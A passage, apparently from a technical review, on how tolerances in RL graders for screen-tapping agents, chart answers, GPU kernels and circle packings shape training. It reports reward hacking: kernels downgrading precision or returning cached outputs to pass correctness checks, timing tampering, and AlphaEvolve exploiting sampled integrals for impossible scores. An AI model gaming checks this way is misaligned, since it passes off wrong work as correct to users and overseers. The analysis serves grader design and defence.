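The case against the 14% rule therefore rests on geometry and on Wu and colleagues' judgment about toggles. Their paper and the others above used the limit to evaluate finished agents, and none trained a policy with it as a reward. Any prediction about such training is an inference from other experiments, mainly the arithmetic ones in which a 10% tolerance led to a plateau.

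A calculation shows why a plateau would be likely. Suppose a policy's taps are normally distributed around the center of the switch, with a standard deviation of 60 pixels both horizontally and vertically. The table gives the share of taps that each rule would accept and the share of eight-rollout groups in which every rollout would get the same verdict.

| Rule | Taps accepted | Groups with no learning signal |
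|---|---|---|
| Inside the switch | 39% | 2% |
| 4%, normalized | 41% | 2% |
| 14% of the width | 96% | 71% |
| 14%, normalized | 99% | 90% |

This policy misses the switch 61% of the time, but under the normalized 14% rule, nine in ten groups would give it no training signal.

### The flat in-box reward

Training data for grounding usually include the true box, so developers can do without a radius. The simplest reward is 1 for a tap at $(x, y)$ inside the true box $B$ and 0 for any other tap:

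$$R_{\text{hit}} = \mathbf{1}[(x, y) \in B]$$

If the agent predicts a box, the center of that box serves as the tap. *GUI-G1* (Zhou, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports that the screen agents UI-R1 and *GUI-R1* (2025) both learned from this reward. GUI-R1 did better at grounding than the same base models did after its developers fine-tuned them on labeled examples from the same dataset.

Under the flat reward, a tap one pixel outside the box earns the same 0 as a tap on the other side of the screen, so a miss gives the policy no direction for improvement. On small targets, a weak policy may miss with every rollout in a group and learn nothing from that group. Developers have tried to address this by rewarding the overlap between boxes or by giving higher rewards for taps nearer the center.

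### Boxes that shrink and boxes that grow

The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted box $\hat{B}$ and the true box share, divided by the area that they cover together:

$$R_{\text{IoU}} = \frac{|\hat{B} \cap B|}{|\hat{B} \cup B|}$$

IoU and tap accuracy can give very different results. For a target of 100 by 100 pixels, a predicted box with the same left edge and height but a width of 210 pixels has an IoU of 0.48, yet the tap misses because the box's center is outside the target. A box of 10 by 10 pixels in the middle of the target has an IoU of only 0.01, but the tap hits.

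Zhou and colleagues compared the two rewards by training Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct, a small model that reads images and text, on 300 examples each from phones, websites and desktop programs. They used GRPO with eight rollouts per example and no KL penalty, and tracked accuracy, IoU and predicted box size on ScreenSpot during training.

| Reward | Tap accuracy | IoU | Predicted boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
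| In-box | Rose | Fell later in training | Shrank, ending smaller than the targets |
| IoU | Fell | Rose | Grew, ending much larger than the targets |

They call both results reward hacking and attribute them to the samples that GRPO reinforces. They say that small boxes capture the core of the target better and so hit more often, while large boxes tend to have more overlap.

For an agent that only has to tap, however, the growth of the boxes under the IoU reward is worse than their shrinkage under the in-box reward. The in-box reward depends only on the center of the predicted box, so it doesn't constrain the box's size. If the agent taps the center and discards the rest, a shrunken box does no harm, and accuracy rose in this run. The shrinkage matters only if something else uses the box, for example to highlight the element for a user. The growth under the IoU reward was harmful because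 the agent became worse at tapping the right element.

The formula for IoU helps explain the growth. For a target of 100 by 100 pixels, a centered box with sides of 80 pixels scores 0.64 and one with sides of 120 scores 0.69, so erring on the large side is slightly safer. The difference matters more when the prediction is far off. If its center is 110 pixels too far to the right, a box of the correct size scores 0, while one with sides of 150 pixels still overlaps the target and scores 0.05. In a group where every other rollout scores 0, GRPO's division by the standard deviation turns that 0.05 into a large positive advantage.

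Adding the two rewards together didn't reliably solve the problem, because one of them could still dominate. Zhou and colleagues therefore added a third reward for placing the edges of the box correctly. Let $e_1$ to $e_4$ be the errors of the four edges, each as a fraction of the image's width or height. The reward is the harmonic mean of the four values $1 - e_i$:

$$R_{\text{box}} = \frac{4}{\sum_{i=1}^{4} \frac{1}{1 - e_i}}$$

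Adding this term further improved accuracy and IoU and brought the predicted boxes closer to the true size. On its own, the term failed completely, and the model didn't produce answers in the required format. Zhou and colleagues suspect this happened because poor predictions also earn a reward. For example, on the phone described above, a box whose edges are all off by 10% of the screen can miss a switch entirely and still earn 0.9.

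The combined reward keeps this generosity under control through its weights:

$$R = R_{\text{hit}} + 0.25\,R_{\text{IoU}} + 0.125\,R_{\text{box}}$$

A hit earns at least 1. If the center of the predicted box lies outside the target, at most half of the box can overlap the target, so the IoU is at most 0.5 and the total stays below 0.25. A miss therefore can't outscore a hit, and the two extra terms only affect the order within each group.

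Zhou and colleagues' final model reached 90.3% on ScreenSpot and 37.1% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a harder benchmark of professional software on high-resolution screens. These scores don't isolate the effect of the reward, because the model also used a different prompt and a modified version of GRPO. The evidence on box sizes comes from the smaller runs, which used one model and 900 examples.

### Rewards that decay from the center

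A tap near the edge of a button works, but a slightly larger error would miss. The developers of UI-AGILE, another screen agent, used a reward that decays from the center of the target. One formula with this behavior is

$$R_{\text{decay}} = \mathbf{1}[(x, y) \in B]\,\left(1 + e^{-k\,\delta^2}\right)$$

where $\delta$ is the distance from the center as a share of the distance to the edge, and $k$ sets how quickly the bonus fades. A tap in the center earns 2, a tap at the edge earns slightly more than 1, and a miss earns 0.

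This kind of reward continues to produce updates when every rollout hits, which a flat reward can't do. The extra updates aren't always useful, because GRPO rescales the rewards in each group. Suppose four taps all hit and earn 1.00, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97. Their advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, the same as if the gaps between the rewards had been a hundred times larger. Training then pushes the policy away from the 0.97 tap, even though it hit, about as hard as it would from a miss.

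*GUI-G²* (2025) uses Gaussian rewards, one for the predicted point and one for how well the predicted box covers the true one. For a target centered at $(c_x, c_y)$, a Gaussian point reward has the form

$$R_{\text{point}} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{(x - c_x)^2}{\sigma_x^2} + \frac{(y - c_y)^2}{\sigma_y^2}\right]\right)$$

If $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ grow with the width and height of the target, the reward is strict for small icons and lenient for large buttons, unlike a tolerance set as a fixed percentage of the screen. A Gaussian has no edge, so misses also earn some reward, which helps a weak policy. Suppose all four taps in a group miss, at 1.1, 2, 3 and 3 times the distance from the center to the edge, and $\sigma$ equals that distance. The policy would learn nothing from the flat reward, whereas the Gaussian reward gives the nearest miss an advantage of +1.69, which moves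 the policy towards the target.

The same property becomes a risk once the policy regularly hits the target. For example, a group of eight might have two taps in the center, one at the edge, one just outside at 1.1 times the edge's distance from the center, and four far away. The tap just outside earns 0.55, above the group's mean of 0.39, so training makes this miss more likely. A designer can avoid this by never giving a positive advantage to a tap outside the box, but this also removes the guidance in groups where every tap misses.

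A coverage reward treats both boxes as Gaussian distributions and measures their overlap. A standard measure for this is the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which in one dimension is

$$R_{\text{cover}} = \sqrt{\frac{2\,\hat{\sigma}\sigma}{\hat{\sigma}^2 + \sigma^2}}\;\exp\left(-\frac{(\hat{c} - c)^2}{4(\hat{\sigma}^2 + \sigma^2)}\right)$$

Here $\hat{c}$ and $\hat{\sigma}$ describe the predicted box, and $c$ and $\sigma$ the true one. For a rectangle, the coefficient is the product of the horizontal and vertical values. A well-centered box whose sides are all half or all twice the correct length scores 0.80, compared with 0.25 under IoU. Size errors lower the score much less than under IoU, and two boxes that don't touch still get some credit for being close.

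It isn't clear that the extra detail makes agents better. The paper on MAI-UI, a later screen agent, reports that dense rewards, which vary with distance, did about as well as the simple in-box reward. One possible reason is that a tap works equally well anywhere on a button, so training an agent to aim for the center helps only if its taps would otherwise miss the button.

Other training choices can also affect results more than the choice of reward. *GuirlVG* (2025), an empirical study of reinforcement learning for grounding, found that naive reinforcement learning did worse than fine-tuning on labeled examples under equal conditions, while GUI-R1's developers reported the opposite. A high benchmark score from an agent trained with a Gaussian or decaying reward is therefore weak evidence for that reward, unless its developers also trained the same model with the flat reward and changed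 nothing else.

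## Tolerance for numerical answers

A grader can limit the error in a numerical answer to a fixed amount or to a percentage of the reference answer, and the two methods allow different mistakes. Under the 5% rule that many chart benchmarks use, for example, a grader accepts 1995 when the correct year is 2008.

### Absolute and relative tolerance

Let $y$ be the reference and $\hat{y}$ the model's answer. An absolute tolerance $\alpha$ accepts the answer if

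$$|\hat{y} - y| \le \alpha$$

and a relative tolerance $\rho$ accepts it if

$$\frac{|\hat{y} - y|}{|y|} \le \rho$$

| Reference | Accepted within 0.5 | Accepted within 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 to 0.5 | Undefined |
| 0.02 | −0.48 to 0.52 | 0.019 to 0.021 |
| 20 | 19.5 to 20.5 | 19 to 21 |
| 2,010 | 2,009.5 to 2,010.5 | 1,909.5 to 2,110.5 |
| 3,000,000 | 2,999,999.5 to 3,000,000.5 | 2,850,000 to 3,150,000 |

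The absolute tolerance stays the same regardless of the size of the reference answer. When the reference is 0.02, the grader accepts an answer 25 times too large, and even one with the wrong sign. It also rejects an answer that is off by one when the reference is three million.

The range a relative tolerance accepts is proportional to the reference answer, so it shrinks to almost nothing near zero. When the reference is exactly 0, the formula divides by zero. *Structure-Token Evidence-Anchored Reasoning for Scientific Chart Understanding* (Soarez, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by never dividing by less than $10^{-8}$. With that floor, a 5% rule accepts only answers within $5 \times 10^{-10}$ of a reference of 0. A model that reads a bar of height 0 as 0.1 therefore fails, although the same error would pass easily on a bar of height 50.

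A grader can also accept an answer that is within either the absolute or the relative tolerance, much as checks on floating-point programs combine the two. This fixes the relative tolerance being too strict near zero, but the grader still accepts a wide range for large answers.

The range a relative tolerance accepts also depends on where the scale has its zero. For a temperature of 20 °C, a 5% rule accepts 19 to 21 °C. If the grader converts the same temperature to kelvins, the rule accepts the equivalent of 5 to 35 °C. Charts have a similar problem when the axis doesn't start at zero. If the axis runs from 95 to 100, a model can answer 98 for every point and be within 5%.

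### Off-by-one answers

Under a relative tolerance $\rho$, an answer that is off by one passes when the reference is at least $1/\rho$, which is 20 for a 5% tolerance and 100 for a 1% tolerance.

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, found the same step in a much stricter math grader by giving it answers that were wrong by exactly one. The grader first compares the answer and the reference as text, then as numbers with a relative tolerance of one in ten thousand, and finally as symbolic expressions.

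| Size of the reference | Off-by-one answers judged | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10,000 | 1,081 | 0 |
| 10,000 and above | 206 | 206 |

The average false positive rate of 16% depends on how many large answers were in the test set, and it doesn't describe the results for either small or large answers. It would have been zero if the test set had contained only small answers. Three other graders rejected every off-by-one answer, regardless of size.

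Off-by-one errors are typical of counting problems, usually because the model has counted a boundary case twice or not at all. In training, this grader would give full reward for that mistake on every problem with a large answer. Xin audited graders but didn't train a model with them, so the effect on learning is inferred. The effect may be modest, since the instruction-tuned model that Egashira and colleagues trained didn't collapse at 0.01%, the same tolerance Xin's grader uses.

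### The 5% rule for charts

*ChartQA* (2022), a benchmark of questions about charts, took its 5% tolerance from an older benchmark, PlotQA. The tolerance was meant to allow for small errors when a program extracts data from the image of a chart, but it applies to every numerical answer. It has become a convention, and *ChartAgent* (Kaur, Srishankar et al., 2025) lists nine papers that use it.

The rule suits bars without printed values, which readers can only estimate, but it is too loose for years. If the correct answer is 2010, five percent is 100.5, so the rule accepts every year from 1910 to 2110. A model could answer "2010" to every question about a year without looking at the chart and pass whenever the correct year is between 1915 and 2115.

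*EvoChart* (2024), a later benchmark, pointed out this flaw and labeled each question as strict or flexible. Strict questions, such as those about a number printed in the chart, allow no error, and flexible ones allow 5%. *ChartQAPro* (2025) requires exact answers for years but keeps the 5% margin for other numbers. This rule is easier to apply because nobody has to label the questions, but it still accepts wrong answers about printed numbers, such as 42 for a bar labeled 40.

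Some graders leave the arithmetic to a language model. *SketchVL* (2026), for example, prompts the model to require exact years, calculate the relative error of other numbers and accept errors of up to 5%. Kaur and colleagues warn that language models may apply such a threshold inconsistently. They use GPT-4o only to put both answers into the same format, and then check the 5% threshold with ordinary arithmetic.

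The formatting step can also make grading more lenient. In one of their examples, GPT-4o strips the "K" from "5K" to match a reference of 5. This is right if the chart is in thousands. Otherwise, the grader accepts an answer that is a thousand times too large, and tightening the 5% tolerance wouldn't help.

### Training and testing with the same rule

*Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards* (Sinha, Frunza and colleagues, 2026) describes Chart-RVR, a 3-billion-parameter model trained with a 5% relative tolerance in its reward and tested with the same tolerance. Chart-RVR scored 84.6% on ChartQA and 53.4% on EvoChart, while the same base model fine-tuned on worked examples scored 83.1% and 46.1%.

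These scores can't show how much of the gain is real. A score under the 5% rule rises when more answers are exactly right, but also when wrong answers move inside the margin, and it doesn't fall when exact answers become slightly wrong. Moving inside the margin is real progress when the model is estimating a bar's height, but a year or printed number that is slightly off is still wrong. A test with the same tolerance as the training reward can't detect those errors.

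One part of Chart-RVR's reward does favor exact numbers. The model also has to reconstruct the table behind the chart, and a cell earns credit only if it matches exactly. A version of the model scored 38.9% on EvoChart without the rewards for the table and the chart type, and 51.7% with them. But the table reward also teaches the model to find the right data, so this difference doesn't isolate the effect of exact matching.

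Sinha and colleagues also measured how many of the numbers in the model's reasoning were made up, but they used the same 5% margin. They counted a number as supported if it was within 5% of any cell in the table, even one unrelated to the question. The measure therefore isn't an independent check on the tolerance.

Some evidence suggests that a reward with a 5% tolerance can help. *Chart-FR1* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) credits one with raising the average score on five benchmarks from 64.1% to 65.5%, compared with standard GRPO. GPT-5 mini scored three of the benchmarks, with instructions to award a point only if both answers refer to the same thing. The instructions don't mention a 5% margin, so the gain is less likely to come from slack in the grading alone. But neither this comparison nor the one by Sinha and colleagues isolates questions about years, so they don't show whether a policy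 learns to guess years.

Scoring the same answers under several tolerances is more informative than scoring them under one. Kaur and colleagues did this for ChartAgent, which gives GPT-4o tools for measuring bars, slices and axes. The table shows accuracy on ChartBench, where about three quarters of the charts have no printed values.

| Model | 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 5% | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
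| ChartAgent | 40.2 | 59.8 | 67.8 | 71.4 | 76.6 | 79.5 |
| GPT-4o | 39.2 | 42.1 | 46.5 | 54.5 | 57.8 | 63.5 |
| Phi-3 Vision | 35.4 | 38.6 | 44.0 | 55.3 | 56.2 | 58.4 |
| DePlot | 26.0 | 31.2 | 34.9 | 41.4 | 40.3 | 43.2 |

ChartAgent leads GPT-4o by 1 point at a tolerance of 0.1%, by 18 points at 1%, and by 17 points at 5%. Almost all of its advantage at the looser tolerances therefore comes from approximate answers. These are good approximations, since the lead is already there at 1%, and charts without printed values require approximate answers.

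The 5% column may not be fully comparable with the others. DePlot scores lower at 10% than at 5%, which is impossible for a single set of answers because a wider tolerance accepts every answer that a narrower one does. Also, Phi-3 Vision beats GPT-4o only at 5%.

### Rewards that fall as the error grows

Some rewards keep rising as the answer gets closer, even inside the margin. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do MLLMs Really Understand the Charts?*, used a quadratic one. For a relative error $d$ and a limit $\varepsilon$ of 2%, their model ChartReasoner earns

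$$R = \left(1 - \frac{d}{\varepsilon}\right)^2 \quad \text{if } d < \varepsilon$$

and nothing otherwise. They describe the curve as gentle for small errors and steeper towards the limit. The formula does the opposite, and $1 - (d/\varepsilon)^2$ would fit their description.

| Relative error | Flat 2% rule | Published formula | Formula that fits the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
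| 0.1% | 1 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 0.5% | 1 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| 1% | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 1.5% | 1 | 0.06 | 0.44 |

The published formula guards against a plateau better because its reward rises fastest as the error nears zero. Suppose a group of four rollouts has errors of 0, 0.1%, 0.5% and 1%. Under the flat rule, all four get a reward of 1, so the policy learns nothing from them. Under the published formula, their advantages are +1.09, +0.76, −0.39 and −1.45.

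This precision is useful only if the chart can be read that precisely. If the plot is 500 pixels high, one pixel is 0.2% of the axis, so it may be luck which of two very close answers is nearer to the truth. GRPO then magnifies these accidental differences when it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Sinha and colleagues limit this effect by never dividing by less than 1.

Zhang and colleagues chose a 2% tolerance because they found that human estimates "consistently fall within a 2% error margin". But the people they tested on their own benchmark scored only 78.6% under that rule.

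It is also unclear how much the reward helped. The 7-billion-parameter ChartReasoner scored 67.1% when it reasoned step by step. Its base model scored 60.7% with step-by-step reasoning and 66.3% when it answered directly. The comparisons between training methods didn't include a flat 2% reward, so they don't show whether the shape of the reward curve mattered.

### Credit for a known near miss

Sometimes a designer knows in advance which wrong answer to expect. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, trained models on a single competition problem, which asks how many pairs of integers between −100 and 100 satisfy $12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0$. The left side factors into $(3x + 2y)(4x - 3y)$. The first factor is zero for 67 pairs and the second for 51. Adding these gives 118, but that counts (0, 0) twice, so the right answer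 is 117.

The reward was 1 for answering 117 and 0.6 for answering 118. For any other answer, a language model checked the reasoning for five milestones, worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25. Later milestones earned more because Clay and colleagues worried that equal rewards would let a policy stop early with a "good enough" reward. The reward also included penalties for going in circles and for leaving out the required answer format.

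Whether a policy gains by settling for a near miss depends on what it risks by trying for the exact answer. Suppose it can produce the near miss reliably for a reward of $c$. If it tries for the exact answer, it succeeds with probability $p$ and earns 1, or fails and earns $w$. Settling pays better when $c > p + (1 - p)w$, or

$$p < \frac{c - w}{1 - w}$$

| Reward rule | Near miss earns | Failed attempt earns | Trying pays better when $p$ is above |
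|---|---|---|---|
| Flat tolerance | 1 | 0 | Never |
| 2% quadratic rule, near miss off by 0.5% | 0.56 | 0 | 56% |
| 2% quadratic rule, near miss off by 1% | 0.25 | 0 | 25% |
| 0.6 for answering 118 | 0.6 | 0 | 60% |
| The same, with the first four milestones met | 0.6 | 0.35 | 38% |
| The same, if a failed attempt also ends at 118 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0% |

The last row is closest to the competition problem. A policy that has reached 118 risks little by trying for the exact answer, because it only needs to subtract one pair and still earns 0.6 if it doesn't. A policy has more reason to settle for a near miss when the exact answer requires a different and less reliable method, such as measuring a bar instead of guessing its height.

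GRPO can move a policy away from a near miss only if some rollouts in the group score higher. If a group contains seven answers of 118 and one of 117, 118 scores below the mean reward of 0.65, so training pushes the policy away from it. If all eight answers are 118, they all get the same reward, and partial credit gives no more signal than a flat tolerance would.

In Clay and colleagues' experiment, the near-miss credit didn't stop Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from learning the exact answer, 117. Its success rate rose from 3.9% to 92.2%, compared with a rise to only 10.2% when 117 alone was rewarded. The milestones probably account for much of the difference, but the experiment didn't test the near-miss credit separately.

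A second version of the model, which Clay and colleagues had first trained to avoid the correct answer, did get stuck. Under the same reward, it never gave 117 in 128 test samples, though its average reward rose to about 0.6 during training. They interpret this as the model relearning the intermediate steps. But 0.6 is both the total reward for all five milestones and the credit for the near miss, 118, so the average reward can't show whether the model had relearned the whole derivation or only learned to answer 118.

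## Tolerance in checks on fast code and mathematical constructions

In the cases so far, the grader rewarded correctness, so a near miss earned at most as much as an exact answer. Other graders reward something else, such as the speed of a program or the size of a file, and check correctness only to decide whether the output counts. If that check has a tolerance, a slightly wrong output can earn more than an exact one, and the agent gains by using up the error the check allows.

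### Why a less accurate answer can earn more

Let $v(x)$ be the speed, or whatever else output $x$ earns a reward for, $e(x)$ its error and $\tau$ the tolerance. The best score available is

$$V(\tau) = \max\{\,v(x) : e(x) \le \tau\,\}$$

Raising the tolerance $\tau$ only adds outputs to choose from, so it never lowers $V$. When greater accuracy reduces speed, the best-scoring outputs tend to lie close to the tolerance limit.

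Much of the evidence comes from GPU kernels, which are small programs that carry out one step of a neural network's computation on a graphics processor, such as multiplying two matrices. Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, trained OpenAI's GPT-5 to write kernels. Their grader compares a kernel's output with that of a reference program and gives 0 if the largest error is 0.001 or more. A kernel that passes earns

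$$R = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s - 0.8)}}$$

where $s$ is its speed relative to code from a standard compiler. Suppose GRPO trains a policy on this reward, and one group contains four kernels that all pass. Three compute in full precision, and the fourth is faster because it computes less precisely.

| Kernel | Relative speed | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 1.0 | 0.55 | −0.85 |
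| Full precision | 1.1 | 0.57 | −0.56 |
| Full precision | 1.2 | 0.60 | −0.28 |
| Lower precision | 2.0 | 0.77 | +1.70 |

In the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, exact answers and accepted near misses received the same advantage, so training did not favor either. Here, training pushes the policy away from all three accurate kernels.

### How lower-precision arithmetic passes the check

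A grader for kernels can't demand identical outputs. Computers round after every addition, so the result depends on the order of the additions, and a graphics processor does many of them in parallel. In 32-bit arithmetic, for example, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if the computer adds the 1 first and 1 if it adds it last. The usual check therefore allows each element $\hat{y}_i$ of the output to differ from the reference $y_i$ by an absolute term plus a relative term:

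$$|\hat{y}_i - y_i| \le \alpha + \rho\,|y_i|$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\rho$ are the absolute and relative tolerances, as for numerical answers. Tehrani and colleagues' rule is the special case with $\alpha = 0.001$ and $\rho = 0$. The table compares that limit with the error from rounding a result to each of three common number formats.

| Format | Largest relative rounding error | Rounding always stays within 0.001 for values below |
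|---|---|---|
| FP32 (32 bits) | 0.000006% | 32,768 |
| FP16 (16 bits) | 0.05% | 4 |
| BF16 (16 bits, wider range) | 0.4% | 0.5 |

These figures cover only the rounding of the final result. A kernel that computes entirely in FP16 accumulates further errors, so it may fail at smaller values. But many outputs in a neural network are small, and once the tolerance is wide enough for a lower-precision format, the agent gets all of that format's extra speed.

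When the correct outputs are very small, an absolute tolerance may accept almost any small value. A softmax operation turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If the list has 10,000 entries and every probability is below 0.001, a kernel that returns only zeros passes a check with an absolute tolerance of 0.001.

Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, guard against this by rejecting all-zero outputs unless the reference is trivial too. Their benchmark, from the chip maker NVIDIA, contains 235 kernel problems and scores a kernel by how close its running time comes to the theoretical minimum for the hardware. If $T_k$ is the kernel's time, $T_b$ the time of a baseline program and $T_{\text{min}}$ the theoretical minimum, the score is

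$$S = \frac{T_b - T_{\text{min}}}{(T_k - T_{\text{min}}) + (T_b - T_{\text{min}})}$$

A kernel that fails the correctness check scores 0. If the baseline takes 100 microseconds and the minimum is 50, cutting a kernel's time from 80 to 60 raises its score from 0.63 to 0.83, even if the kernel becomes less accurate, as long as it stays within the tolerance. The check also has a third setting, the share of elements that must be within the limit. If that share were 99%, a kernel could leave out ten rows of a thousand-row matrix and still pass.

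Lin and colleagues ran a system of AI agents on the problems and flagged 589 of its submissions, or 14.5%, as exploits. The most common exploit was precision downgrade, in which a kernel computes in a format such as FP16 and converts the result back to FP32. It accounted for 259 kernels, which was 6.4% of all submissions and almost half of those flagged, compared with 134 that tampered with the timing functions. These counts include only the exploits detected by the run-time checks and a language model reading the code. A type check can't reveal the downgrade because the output has the right type after the conversion.

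They responded by tightening the tolerances. For BF16 and FP32 problems, they ran the reference program repeatedly on random inputs, measured how much absolute tolerance it needed, and added a 25% margin. This ties the limit to the reference program's own variation and leaves less room for a lower-precision format than a round number such as 0.001 might.

Tehrani and colleagues list six exploits they observed, such as launching a kernel and ignoring its output, but not precision downgrade. Their model may not have used it, or they may not have regarded it as an exploit, since a kernel within 0.001 counts as correct under their definition. Training raised the share of correct kernels from 43.7% to 77.0% but average relative speed only from 0.73 to 0.81, so there is no sign of a large gain in speed from lower precision. They point out that their reward gave little weight to speed.

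### When lower precision is legitimate

Engineers often run neural networks in 16-bit or 8-bit formats because these are faster and the rounding usually does little harm. In 33 of the SOL-ExecBench problems, low-precision arithmetic is part of the assignment. Whether low precision is an optimization or a cheat therefore depends on what the user has been told to expect.

Lin and colleagues accept that some FP32 problems don't need all 32 bits. They let a kernel use lower precision internally if the input and output types match and the result meets tight tolerances. Under this rule, the tolerance determines whether lower precision counts as an optimization or an exploit, and a loose tolerance allows the exploit.

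Passing the check on test inputs also doesn't guarantee that a kernel is accurate enough in use. FP16 can't represent numbers above 65,504, so a downgraded kernel may work on small random inputs and return infinity on larger ones. A grader that tests one kernel at a time doesn't measure how errors add up when a network runs many kernels in a row. If each of 60 layers adds a relative error of 0.1%, the total is about 0.8% if the errors are independent and about 6% if they all have the same sign.

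Lower precision is a legitimate optimization if the specification allows it, the code shows it clearly, and the results stay accurate on the inputs users will have. If the user asked for a 32-bit calculation, returning 32-bit numbers with only three reliable digits is cheating.

### Cached outputs that pass

A tolerance can also accept a kernel that does no computation for a new input. *CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to write faster kernels, with the speedup over a reference program as the reward. Some of the kernels stored their output under the memory address of the input and returned that old output when a new input arrived at the same address. The old output should fail the correctness check, because the new input contains different numbers. In a few cases it passed, because it differed from the correct output by less than the threshold at every position.

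A kernel that returns an old answer can pass when the output hardly depends on the particular input. Suppose a kernel has to average a million random numbers between 0 and 1. The answer is nearly always within 0.001 of 0.5, so an old answer is usually close enough to a new one. With a tolerance of 0.001, a kernel that kept returning its first answer would pass five further tests more than nine times in ten, but a thousand further tests only about one time in five. Li and colleagues test each kernel on 1,000 random inputs because they found the five used in earlier work insufficient. For this kernel, a smaller tolerance or inputs with a different average would help more than extra inputs of the same kind.

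They also limited how much a sudden gain could influence training by standardizing the rewards and capping them at 1.5 standard deviations from the mean. Such a cap would reduce the lower-precision kernel's advantage in the earlier example from +1.70 to +1.50. The agent would learn the exploit more slowly, but training would still favor it over honest kernels. They therefore had a second model examine any code whose reward jumped, and included the three most similar known exploits in that model's prompt.

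### Packing 26 circles in a square

For mathematical constructions, we can calculate more precisely how much a tolerance can add to a score. One popular test problem is to place 26 circles in a unit square, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Several systems have language models write and revise search programs for this problem, and a grader scores the programs by the packings they find. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve reached a sum of 2.63586276. Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, then reported a better packing from an open-source system of the same kind.

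AlphaEvolve's grader allows no tolerance. For ShinkaEvolve, Lange and colleagues used a grader from OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve. That grader lets circles overlap or cross the edge of the square by up to one millionth. *ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) also used OpenEvolve's limit and lists ShinkaEvolve's as one ten-millionth, but the ShinkaEvolve paper gives one millionth.

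A slack of $\tau$ can add at most $26\tau$ to the sum of the radii, or 0.000026 when $\tau = 10^{-6}$. This is because shrinking every radius by $\tau$ in any packing that passes removes all overlaps and edge crossings, which makes the packing exact and lowers the sum by $26\tau$.

A closer calculation gives a smaller figure. Allowing a slack of $\tau$ everywhere has the same effect as making the sides of the square longer by $\tau$ and then letting every radius grow by $\tau/2$. If $V(0)$ is the best exact sum, the best sum with slack is

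$$V(\tau) = (1 + \tau)\,V(0) + 13\tau \approx V(0) + 15.6\,\tau$$

| Slack | Most it can add to the best sum |
|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.0000156 |
| One in ten million | 0.0000016 |
| Zero | 0 |

ShinkaEvolve's lead over AlphaEvolve is much larger than this:

| Packing | Check | Sum of radii | Lead over AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShinkaEvolve, as quoted by Wang and colleagues | Relaxed | 2.635983283 | 0.000121 |
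| ShinkaEvolve, main run | Relaxed | 2.635983099 | 0.000120 |
| The same packing after repair | Exact | 2.635982839 | 0.000120 |
| ShinkaEvolve, separate run | Exact | 2.635977709 | 0.000115 |
| AlphaEvolve | Exact | 2.635862760 | |

The highest figure may be a misprint, since Wang and colleagues give 2.63598283 elsewhere, which matches the repaired packing. Either way, the lead is more than seven times what the slack could have added, and it remains under the exact check.

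The main run also used very little of the tolerance its grader allowed, which shows that an agent doesn't automatically use up a tolerance even when doing so would raise its score. Lange and colleagues made the packing exact by reducing each radius by one in a hundred million, a hundredth of the tolerance. The winning program used a standard numerical optimizer, which searches for solutions that meet the true constraints and misses them only by its own small error.

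### Relaxed search with exact repair

Lange and colleagues defend the relaxed check as a useful substitute for the exact one during the search, provided that someone makes the result exact afterwards. Their separate run with the exact check needed more attempts to find its solution and reached a final sum 0.000005 lower than that of the repaired packing. This supports their view somewhat, but it compares only two runs of a random process.

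In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tested AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems, including the kissing problem, which asks how many spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. The grader added up the overlaps, and the search tried to bring the total to zero. Rounding often makes exactly zero unreachable, so they accepted totals below roughly $10^{-20}$ and then used a mathematical argument to show that an exact arrangement exists nearby. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve raised the largest known number of spheres from 592 to 593.

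Repair works in both cases because the grader checks every constraint and the tolerance limits how far each one can be off. For the circles, the grader checks 325 pairs and compares each circle against four edges, and a tiny reduction in the radii fixes every violation. A kernel that computed in FP16 has no equivalent repair, because correcting its output means running the calculation again in FP32, which removes the speed that earned the reward.

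### Checks at sample points

Some conditions must hold at infinitely many points, such as a function being positive everywhere. If a grader tests such a condition at only finitely many points, a solution can violate it by any amount between them. Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve exploited such gaps instead of finding genuine solutions.

Their clearest case is the first problem they tried, which was to find a function that makes a certain ratio of integrals as large as possible. Mathematicians had already proved that the ratio can't exceed 0.411. The grader estimated the integrals numerically, and AlphaEvolve could propose any function. It always ended up with a highly irregular function that exploited the integration method and got an impossibly high score.

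For example, the function $\sin^2(100\pi x)$ has an average of 0.5 between 0 and 1, but it is zero at every multiple of 0.01. A grader that samples only those points calculates an integral of 0. If the integral is in the denominator of the score, the agent can make the score arbitrarily large. A small repair would not turn such a function into a real solution.

Georgiev and colleagues would now restrict the search to step functions with a fixed step size, which gave them improved bounds on several related problems. In another problem, the score depended on where a function last changes sign. They compared a fast grader that used floating-point numbers, which they describe as leaky, with a slower one that used exact fractions.

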